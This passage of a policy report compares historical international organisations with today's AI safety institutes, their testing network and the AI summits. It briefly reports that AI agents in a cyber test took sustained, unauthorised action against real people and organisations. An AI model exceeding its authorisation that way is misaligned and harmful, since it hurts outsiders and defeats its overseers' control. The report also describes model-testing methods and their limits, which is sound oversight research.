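Deaths rose from 6 per cent in 1979–88 to 18 per cent in 1989–98, which is hard to explain without the end of the Cold War, so Eilstrup-Sangiovanni is probably right that major upheavals are dangerous. Debre and Dijkstra argue convincingly that organisations often survive conflict among their members, and that large ones rarely die even in an upheaval. Dijkstra and Debre later found that about 10 per cent of major organisations had died, compared with 33 per cent of minor ones. They classed an organisation as major if it had a large membership, strong institutions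 or a substantial staff.

### Does competition shorten an organisation's life?

Reinsberg (2024), in *Institutional overlap and the survival of intergovernmental organisations*, finds that overlap with other organisations goes with longer survival on average. The computing bureau in Rome, however, lost its paying members to an overlapping UNESCO programme.

Reinsberg measures overlap by comparing what organisations do and the subjects they work on. Suppose one body collects information and sets standards, and another does both and also monitors compliance. They share two tasks, so their task overlap is 2/√(2 × 3), or about 0.82. If the first works only on technical affairs and the second on technical affairs and security, their subject overlap is 1/√(1 × 2), or about 0.71. Multiplying the two gives a combined score of about 0.58. Reinsberg then averages each organisation's scores with all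 other existing organisations.

The estimated chance of survival rises from 57.5 per cent for organisations with the lowest overlap at founding to 89.7 per cent for those with the highest. These are extremes, so typical organisations differ less. The link appears only for overlap with bodies that share some members, and mainly where many powerful states belong. Reinsberg concludes that these states like having several organisations to choose from, so that they can take each issue to the one most likely to give them what they want.

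This explanation is reasonable, but Reinsberg says the tests do not establish cause. Governments may create several bodies for a subject and keep them all open because they care about the subject. There are also exceptions to the average, such as the computing bureau.

### Does a large staff cause survival?

Governments may give large staffs to the organisations they already want to keep, which can make the link between staff size and survival misleading. Suppose, as an invented example, that governments value 50 organisations and care little about another 50. They let 5 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second die, regardless of staff size. They give large staffs to 40 of the valued organisations and to 5 of the others.

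On average, 4 of the 45 organisations with large staffs will die (about 9 per cent), compared with 18.5 of the 55 with small staffs (about 34 per cent). A researcher who could not observe how much governments valued each organisation would see far fewer deaths among those with large staffs, even though staff size had no effect. Debre and Dijkstra take account of several other features, but none directly measures how much governments want an organisation to continue.

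Another problem is that Debre and Dijkstra take their staff figures from the last year in which an organisation appears in their data, when a dying organisation may already have lost most of its staff. They have exact numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the missing numbers are for organisations that ended. They classed an organisation as small when they found no sign of a sizeable staff in the historical literature. Short-lived organisations leave fewer records, so some may be in the wrong group.

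A check of older yearbooks found that few organisations had crossed the 50-person line. Only two had shrunk below it, and six had grown past it. This makes it less likely that shrinking staffs explain the whole result, but the yearbooks checked go back only to the 1950s, and some staff numbers were never recorded.

The model also estimates a dozen effects from no more than 36 deaths. With so few, two or three more deaths among large organisations could change the estimate for staff considerably. If Debre and Dijkstra had treated the League as replaced, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni does, they would have counted three deaths among large organisations instead of four.

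Staff may still be useful despite these problems. The International Labour Organization, for example, could hardly have built up its contacts in Washington without permanent staff. But the statistics cannot show whether giving 60 staff to a body that governments do not want would save it.

These datasets also leave out informal groups. Debre and Dijkstra cite research by Vabulas and Snidal that found such groups "remarkably durable", which suggests that institutions can last without a large secretariat.

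### Surviving without working

In her study of economic organisations since 1950, Gray classed about 52 per cent as alive, 38 per cent as zombies that were making little or no progress, and about 10 per cent as dead. A survival study would count the zombies as living and report that 90 per cent had survived, although more than two-fifths of those survivors were zombies. Reinsberg used Gray's data on 43 regional economic organisations and found that 35 had been zombies in at least one year.

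Some features that prolong an organisation's life may also help it continue without achieving much. Reinsberg finds that overlap makes organisations with few powerful members more likely to become zombies, though it has the opposite effect where powerful states are well represented. A large staff could also prolong either a useful organisation or an ineffective one, since officials have reason to keep it open whether they find useful new tasks or mainly want to protect their jobs and pensions.

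Gray stresses the quality of staff. She adds that organisations compete for good officials, and that location matters because talented people are more willing to move to some cities than others. Founders often choose a headquarters to satisfy a member government, but on her account the choice can affect the organisation's performance for decades.

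## How far do these cases carry over to AI?

Most of the organisations in these studies dealt with tariffs, rivers, armies or diseases. The only one that worked on computing, the bureau in Rome, closed before the web existed. The evidence that governments are reluctant to punish a powerful rule-breaker still applies well to AI. The evidence about withdrawal applies less well, because most AI bodies aren't based on a treaty and their members have little to withdraw from.

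### How to test a comparison

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May set out a procedure for officials comparing a current situation with a past one. As Donato (2024) explains in *A Framework for Foresight*, they asked officials to write down what was known, unclear and presumed about the current situation, and then to list its likenesses to the past case and its differences from it. If there were fewer than three of each, May thought the comparison needed more discussion. Officials were also asked to say what new evidence would change their minds. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), about American decisions on Vietnam, suggests why this discipline is needed. Khong found that officials tended to choose comparisons for their surface likeness and to keep them after colleagues had pointed out the differences.

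To see which differences between a historical case and AI matter, it helps to write the historical lesson as a chain of causes and ask which differences would stop one cause from leading to the next. In Donato's account of the Cuban missile crisis, for example, President Kennedy's advisers dropped comparisons with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but a comparison between an American air strike on Cuba and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy not to strike. The two situations had little in common apart from the surprise attack, which was the feature that mattered for the decision.

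It also helps to look for cases that suggest the opposite lesson. The political scientist Alexander George called it dangerous to draw lessons from a single case. Even a well-tested comparison has limits. *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?* quotes May, who wrote in 1973 that analogies are best used "to point out criteria for a choice" and did not think they could determine the choice itself.

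### Enforcement

In the League's enforcement failures, a member broke a rule and the others knew it. Punishing the offender would have required large sacrifices, so they delayed or chose mild measures, and the offender kept its gains. The later steps would probably look much the same for AI, since few governments would want to risk their trade or security ties with the United States or China to enforce an AI agreement. The earlier steps, in which a member breaks a rule and the others know it, differ more for AI.

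Most AI bodies share research or issue declarations, so member governments have few binding duties to breach. The League's experience with sanctions is therefore mainly a warning about future AI treaties and explains little about how today's bodies perform.

A violation would also be harder to see. Everyone knew that Italy had invaded Ethiopia, but a company can train an AI model inside an ordinary data centre. Many proposals focus on the specialised chips needed for training because these are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Hatz notes that the comparison with uranium is limited because chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect, and because anyone can copy a finished model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Mauricio Baker, in a study that Hatz reviews, still argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking past nuclear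 treaties if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

Limits on computing power also weaken as training methods improve. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a treaty would have to lower its limit by 90 per cent every two years to keep the same capability out of reach, whereas limits on uranium face no equivalent problem on this scale.

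Counting chips also reveals little about what a model can do or how it behaves. Somebody has to test the model, which usually requires the consent of the private company that owns it. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, but readers could not check most of the reasoning.

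Privately owned facilities can still be inspected. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers a large private industry. Wasil and colleagues explain that each member must set up a national authority and pass laws to apply the treaty at home. A member can also request a short-notice inspection of another member, which the accused state cannot refuse. The treaty organisation's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours, so on paper the inspection goes ahead if the council delays.

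The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff until 1991. Western governments learned its full scale only after two senior scientists defected. AI research resembles biology in that the same laboratory can do both harmless and dangerous work. Without inspection, an AI treaty could fail in the same way.

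Inspection would still not solve the League's problem of getting governments to act on violations. Chemical weapons inspectors found that Syria had used banned weapons, and members suspended some of its rights in 2021, but Russia protected Syria with its veto in the UN Security Council. An AI treaty would need both a way to detect violations and governments willing to act on them, and that willingness is at least as hard to secure as detection.

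### How much faster does AI move?

METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. This was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. At that rate, task length grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over m months. The table applies this formula to some of the delays in the historical cases.

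| Historical delay | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Ethiopia to first League sanctions | 6½ weeks | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| Notice to leave the GATT | 60 days | 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| American notice to leave the WHO | 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Seizure of Manchuria to the League's verdict | 17 months | 4.7 | 26 times |
| Notice to leave the League | 2 years | 6.7 | 100 times |

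The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long humans take, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. Within that margin, the League's notice period would cover 6 to 7.5 doublings. The task lengths themselves are less certain. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

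Doublings of an AI system's time horizon are not always equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The distortion is mostly between about 2 and 30 minutes, a range the best models have already passed, so it does little to weaken the table.

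The length of the tasks a model can complete does not directly measure how dangerous it is, and nobody knows whether the trend will last another two years. But the comparison shows how much delay would be tolerable under an AI agreement. An AI body that responded as quickly as the League did over Ethiopia would act before models had changed much. If it took as long as the League did over Manchuria, developers would long since have replaced the systems it was judging.

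Because AI develops quickly, treaty rules that name particular models or set fixed limits will soon be out of date. Members could instead agree on a purpose and let technical staff update the limits, though governments would then have to accept rules they had not individually approved.

### Exit

When a great power leaves a treaty organisation, it takes away money and co-operation, and the organisation may be unable to do its work with the members that remain. In an informal AI body, a government can stop sending people or sharing information without giving notice, and there may be no record that it withdrew.

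Treaty members sometimes do the same thing. Russia stopped American nuclear inspections under the New START treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. The treaty's limits on warheads still formally applied, and Russia promised to keep to them, but the United States had lost its main way of checking that it did.

A member that leaves an international body loses only the benefits it was getting from it. *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* (Jankovic, 2020), a summary of a paper by Jacob Greenspon, compares AI with fields such as trade and forestry. It argues that countries that refuse to join global AI rules are generally no worse off than those that sign. That is plausible for bodies that publish everything they produce, but founders could give countries more to lose by staying out. Ho and colleagues suggest reserving access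 to advanced AI or computing power for members, or restricting imports of AI from countries that do not meet the standards. Governments already use a similar penalty in aviation, where they can refuse flights from countries that lack international certification.

These incentives would work better on most countries than on the two leaders. The United States and China can build their own models, and withholding chips from a rival gives it a reason to develop a separate supply.

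The effect of a state's exit depends on whether the remaining members can do the work without it. The WHO coped with the Soviet bloc's absence partly because it could run most of its programmes without Soviet help. If the United States left an AI network, the other members could still compare test methods, but they could not examine an American company's unreleased models unless the company agreed.

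### Membership

Barrett's model of ten equal countries is a poor guide to AI because the United States and China matter more than all the others. If either stays out of an AI body, adding more countries cannot make up for its absence.

Having only two leaders could make a deal easier, since two governments can negotiate without a large conference. Wasil and colleagues point to the American–Russian nuclear treaties as a possible model. But they also note that a dispute over something else, in this case the war in Ukraine, can end the co-operation.

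The rivals would also need a reason to accept limits. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability means and see a benefit in mutual restraint. A proposal that preserves one country's lead will look unfair to its rival, as the Baruch Plan did to the Soviet Union. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and no event has made the danger as plain as the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

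The number of countries that an AI body needs to include could grow. In 2020 Jankovic described AI as having low barriers to entry, which was reasonable for software that uses AI but not for the most advanced models. By 2023 Ho and colleagues thought the cost of building such models put them beyond many societies. But if the cost of a given capability keeps falling, many more countries will eventually be able to build systems that only the leaders can build now. Founders could start with the leaders, but they would need a way to bring in others before then.

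AI bodies have to decide whether to admit companies as members, a question the League never faced. Excluding companies would deprive a body of the people who know the technology best, but giving them votes would let them help write the rules for their own products. The ILO gave employers votes but balanced them with votes for governments and unions. In AI, no group is as obvious a choice to balance the companies.

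### What have scholars drawn from the precedents?

Hatz's 2025 review covers 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and concludes that the comparison is valuable even though the two technologies differ greatly. The comparison supplies concepts such as deterrence, identifies failed approaches to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, one group of researchers adapted the idea of mutually assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back because its rivals could sabotage its AI projects. The review's main weakness is that it treats both similarities and differences as useful, so it is hard to imagine a finding that would count against the comparison. A concept that helps discussion can also lead governments to the wrong policy.

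Wasil and colleagues studied five security arrangements covering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and exports of sensitive goods. They concluded that AI agreements will need strong verification, technical expertise, and benefits that persuade countries to take part. They also warned about requiring consensus for decisions. Russia has used the consensus rule in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which co-ordinates export controls, to block updates to the lists of controlled goods, and other members have had to act outside the arrangement.

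Five cases cannot show how much verification contributes by itself, because the agreements differ in their members and obligations. The summary and the case study also give different reasons why the United States rejected an inspection plan for the biological weapons treaty in 2001. The summary attributes the rejection to worries about commercial secrets, while the case study mainly cites doubts that the plan would catch cheats. This matters for AI because better protection for company secrets would answer only the first objection.

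Ho and colleagues proposed four possible institutions:

- A commission to assess the evidence on AI, similar to the UN's climate science panel.
- A governance organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, with aviation and nuclear bodies as precedents.
- A partnership to give poorer countries access to AI, modelled partly on the vaccine alliance Gavi.
- A joint safety research project, along the lines of the European physics laboratory CERN.

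They list serious doubts about each, including slow standard-setting, political interference, the spread of dangerous technology and the difficulty of getting access to companies' models. Their candour is useful, especially since several of them worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI. But most of their precedents are organisations that survived, which shows that such institutions are possible but not how often attempts to create them succeed. One exception is the Atomic Development Authority, their model for holding dangerous technology, which never opened.

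Cihon and colleagues asked in 2020 whether one organisation should oversee AI. They concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but a badly designed one might be worse than many separate bodies. They recommended monitoring whether the existing bodies conflicted, co-operated and filled gaps. This advice is sensible but hard to act on, because they deliberately did not say what the central body would do. They also wrote before the most advanced models had become a major concern for governments.

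### Does AI need a central organisation?

Cihon and colleagues describe a serious case against creating a single flagship organisation. Separate bodies can start sooner, try different approaches and learn from one another. If one fails, the others continue, whereas the public failure of a flagship might discredit later attempts. A new organisation could also make things worse by drawing attention away from bodies that already have experience.

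Separate bodies can also work against each other. The ozone treaty encouraged substitute chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. Powerful states can take an issue to whichever forum suits them best, and Cihon and colleagues find that the United States led most of the successful attempts to do this. Co-ordination may emerge eventually, as it did when the GATT and other trade agreements came together in the WTO, but that also took decades.

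The case against a central organisation is persuasive for research, testing methods and technical standards, because a gap in one body's work does limited harm and another body can fill it. Limits on dangerous AI are different, because one major developer outside the rules could defeat their purpose. Even so, these limits mainly need a common rule that binds the leading states. A treaty between the United States and China, with its own inspectors, could provide that without a worldwide organisation. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the real problem may be geopolitical, in which case no arrangement of institutions will solve it.

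### Features for judging AI bodies

Some features that seemed important in the historical cases are of little use for AI. The studies disagree about whether a larger membership helps, and a long notice period for withdrawal does little when members can stop taking part without formally leaving. Formal clauses for amending or reviewing a treaty showed no clear effect on survival. Seven other features are more useful, because the reasons they mattered in the historical cases also apply to AI.

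| Feature | What to ask about an AI body | Historical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Does a treaty or law give it duties and powers that outlast a change of government? | Members cannot enforce duties that do not exist, though the GATT worked on a provisional basis |
| Staff and money | Does it have its own permanent staff and several sources of funds? | Bodies with more than 50 staff died less often; the computing bureau depended on three countries |
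| Who is in | Do the United States, China and the leading companies take part? | American oil weakened the League's sanctions |
| Decision rule | Can one member block action or prevent updates? | Brazil blocked Germany's entry to the League in March 1926 |
| Checking and response | Can it examine advanced models, and who must act on what it finds? | Inspectors exposed German violations, but governments did little |
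| Cost of leaving | What would a member lose if it stopped taking part tomorrow? | The Soviet Union ended its Security Council boycott after missing the votes on Korea |
| Continuing useful service | Would members still need its work during a crisis? | The drug boards kept operating through the Second World War |

How much each of these features counts should depend on the type of body. A research network mainly needs good staff, steady funding and work that its members use, and it can manage without enforcement powers. A body meant to limit dangerous AI needs the leading states as members, access to their companies' models and a prompt response to violations. Without these, a secure budget and a sound legal basis may help it survive for decades even if it isn't doing its job.

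## How do the AI safety institutes and their network compare?

AI safety institutes are government-backed offices that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain's, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has tested models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An international network of such offices has ten members. They test models in similar ways but differ greatly in funding and legal power. Most can examine an unreleased model only if the company that built it agrees. The network helps them compare methods but has no power over companies or its own members.

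### How a test works and who can stop it

An institute needs access to a model before it can test it. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but a closed or unreleased one requires an agreement with the company. In May 2026 the American institute signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements cover tests before release, further assessments afterwards and joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The British government has memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, and UK AISI reports that all of them include commitments to work with the institute. These arrangements are voluntary, so a company can refuse access or give it too late to affect the release.

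The kind of access also affects what testers can find. In July 2026 the British and American institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a week after its launch and before its weights were public. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's hosting set-up limited them to a selection of their tests. They tested the closed American models in the comparison with system-level safeguards switched off, which outsiders normally cannot do without the developer's help.

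Testers then choose tasks and settings. *Best Practice*, a guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished in July 2026, advises them to decide first what they want to measure and why. They should avoid tests so easy that all the best models score alike. They should also adjust prompts and settings to bring out what the model can do, called capability elicitation, because a clumsy prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless. If another AI model marks the answers, people should check a sample of the marks.

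Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show how reliably it could do this again, since one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. The other main result is more certain. On 41 tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

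Institutes can also tell a company about weaknesses so it can fix them. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said its work with the American testers revealed two new vulnerabilities. But neither the British nor the American institute can hold up a release if a company ignores its findings. A government can also stop its own institute from publishing its findings. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the American institute to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

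### Money, law and access

| Institute | Legal basis | Money and staff | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of the science and technology ministry | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Voluntary agreements |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Part of the Commerce Department, with no law of its own | $10 million a year; very small | Voluntary agreements |
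| EU AI Office | The EU's AI Act | More than 125 staff in 2025, for all its duties | The European Commission can demand it |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | A government programme | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Voluntary |
| French institute (INESIA) | A partnership of existing public bodies | Relies on its partners' staff | Voluntary |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American centre's budget at about an eighth of the British one's. The American centre has less money even though the industry it examines is largely in its own country.

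The EU has the strongest legal position. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require access to a general-purpose model to test it. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026. It is not yet clear whether the Commission would use the strongest of them against a large American company, knowing that the American government might retaliate.

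Britain has no comparable powers, but companies have reason to want its testers' expertise. In April 2026 its institute showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries then wanted to learn from the institute's work (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Good staff can gain access that the law does not provide, but this access is fragile because a company is most likely to stop co-operating when it expects bad results.

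### What the renamings changed

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

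The second American renaming probably means little for the centre's work. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the whole federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, and that some experts call the choice more aspirational than accurate.

The first American renaming mattered more because it came with new instructions. The centre still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it also assesses the AI systems of America's adversaries. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out its mandate in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which puts the centre in an awkward position in a scientific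 network that includes the EU, the member with the most extensive AI law.

Some supporters of AI safety work welcomed the 2025 change. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, saw the centre's new focus as a sign that the administration considered innovation and security compatible, and asked Congress to give the centre enough resources and authority. Congress has not yet decided, but a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

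UK AISI has kept publishing awkward findings since it was renamed, including some about itself. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### The American centre in late 2026

The centre has lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026). The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence.

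The centre has also lost influence to the intelligence agencies. An executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models", and NIST's director is only consulted on the design of the process, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), notes that these assessments may build on the centre's existing evaluations, so its work could still affect the outcome.

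The order also called for a voluntary testing framework for developers. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House planned to show the details only to the companies concerned. The White House finished the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In November, the administration refused to give key documents to a non-profit group that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

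Some of the centre's work has come out since the reported order to stop publishing, so the Associated Press's November claim that it had stopped publishing its research is too sweeping. The joint Kimi K3 report came out in July. In October Scale AI released a test it had developed with the centre, consisting of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. In November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, including harmful ones (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

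The centre still publishes methods and assessments of Chinese models, but it seems to have stopped reporting how individual American models perform, which is the information the public has most reason to want from an American testing office. Congress began asking for an explanation in August.

### From the Seoul statement to a best-practice guide

The network began with a statement of intent on AI safety science, released at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. It launched in San Francisco that November with the United States as chair. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but take part only through the EU.

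At first the members concentrated on joint tests, in which several institutes try the same model and compare their results. In the first test, American, British and Singaporean testers used Meta's Llama 3.1, which required no special access because anyone could download it. Members published the results of a third exercise, on AI agents, when they met in Vancouver in July 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the work on cybersecurity. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports that Australia took part in both parts with the help of four outside organisations. This let a smaller member contribute without a large institute of its own.

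At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

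UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of agreement and five open questions that the members published in February 2026. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and check performance in different languages. They could not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be. They also left open whether each test should rest on a "risk model", an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm.

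By the time the network met in Seoul in July 2026, three members had published papers on the other open questions, as described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems instead of just the models inside them. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about dangerous details such as chemical data or ways around safeguards. France advised evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test could change.

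The best-practice guide, which the network completed at the same time, is competent but narrow. It covers the use of existing automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out how to interpret the results, how to test safeguards, and studies of how models tend to behave and how much they help people. It refers readers elsewhere for most of the special problems of testing agents. Network members say their next guidance will give particular attention to agents, but they are already late. About seven months passed between the San Diego meeting and the guide. The length of task that leading models could complete would have grown almost fourfold in that time, at the doubling time of about 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026.

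### Who is missing?

China is the most important country outside the network. It has a loose counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, set up in 2025. Members test Chinese models, which gives them some information about what China can build but no insight into its unreleased systems, and Chinese researchers have no say in the methods. The United States would probably oppose admitting China. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the aims of American participation, along with promoting innovation and reflecting American values.

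India is not a member either, although it announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025. The network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026, but India was still not among the members Britain listed that July. Admitting India should be easier than admitting China, and would help the network test how well safeguards work across languages.

Companies join some of the discussions without being members, though the institutes still depend on them for access.

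### How strong is the network?

| Feature | The network in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statement of intent, with no treaty or binding duties |
| Staff and money | No secretariat of its own; Britain coordinates |
| Who is in | The United States but not China; companies take part as guests |
| Decision rule | Agreement among members, who can also publish separately |
| Checking and response | None |
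| Cost of leaving | Very low, because the guidance is public |
| Continuing useful service | Shared testing methods, some of which others also provide |

The network lacks binding duties and enforcement powers, but a research network has little need for them. It also lacks a formal voting rule, which does little harm because Singapore, Canada and France could each publish a paper without waiting for the other nine members to approve it.

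The network's funding is a greater worry. Britain provides the coordination, and the guide builds heavily on an American draft, so a change of policy in either country could slow the work considerably. If America left, Britain would not automatically lose access to American models, since its agreements are with the companies. Kendall's plan to work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada also gives Britain other partners. But the network would lose the member with the closest ties to most leading developers.

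A member can also stop taking part without formally leaving. Kenya remains in the network but was not among the nine members that Australia listed at the Vancouver meeting. If the Trump administration lost interest, it could stop taking part without issuing an order like the one of January 2026.

Nothing happens when a member's government disregards what the institutes have agreed. In February the American centre joined the others in calling for transparent, repeatable tests, but by August the US government was keeping its framework for testing frontier models secret. There may be good reasons to hide some cyber tests, and the members accept that evaluators should sometimes withhold details. But the network has no procedure for asking whether a particular government has withheld too much.

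The network's best protection would be work that its members cannot easily get elsewhere. The computing bureau in Rome lacked such work, and the network so far has only some. For subjects outside its scope, the guide refers readers to NIST, METR and the research organisation RAND, which would continue without the network. Agreement among ten governments is harder to replace. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, and a shared method could spare them from proving this differently in every country.

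### Retreat or refocusing?

One reading of the network's name change is that its members gave up on safety to please the United States. The timing fits, since the US government had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months earlier. The American centre also hosted the San Diego meeting. Ministers now talk more about trust and adoption than about danger. The network's first guide leaves out tests of safeguards and of models' tendency to misbehave, both of which are central to safety. The British and American accounts of the network's work in 2026 describe guidance and discussion, and mention no fourth joint test.

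The members may instead have chosen work they could agree on and do well. UK AISI describes the change as a shared commitment to rigorous evidence. Measurement had been central to the network from the start, and technical tasks like it have helped other bodies last, though young ones often close in their first two decades. The topics left out of the guide are also harder to standardise. Canada and Singapore still call their offices safety institutes, and Britain and the United States went on testing Kimi K3 together for dangerous abilities.

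American pressure probably explains much of the name change, although the evidence is circumstantial. It explains the work itself less well, because a group starting from simple, automated tests would have produced a similar guide under either name. The two explanations are compatible. A technical programme can survive because it avoids findings that would anger its most powerful member, as the labour organisation did when it gave up its convention on free trade unions in the 1920s.

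The network's next few publications should help show which reading is closer to the truth. If members have only postponed the harder subjects, guidance on agents should lead to guidance on safeguards and on how models behave, and joint tests should resume. If they are retreating, the guidance will cover only tests that no company or government objects to. The most informative evidence would be a joint report on a leading American model that included results its developer disliked. Records of who proposed the new name, and when, would also help. A proposal from before June 2025 would weaken the case that American pressure led to the new name, while a draft changed at Washington's request would strengthen it.

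## How do the AI summits compare?

The institutes compare testing methods, while heads of government and ministers discuss AI at a separate series of summits. They have held four since November 2023 and plan a fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The series has no founding treaty, budget or permanent staff. Each host country chooses the theme, pays for the event and organises a declaration that other governments can sign. Over the four meetings, the number of signatories roughly tripled and the main subject moved from extreme risks to investment and development.

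### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop national policies, support a research network and meet again in 2024, but no government was required to change a law or test a model.

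The more practical talks took place without China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the second day, lists ten countries, the EU and a group of leading AI companies.

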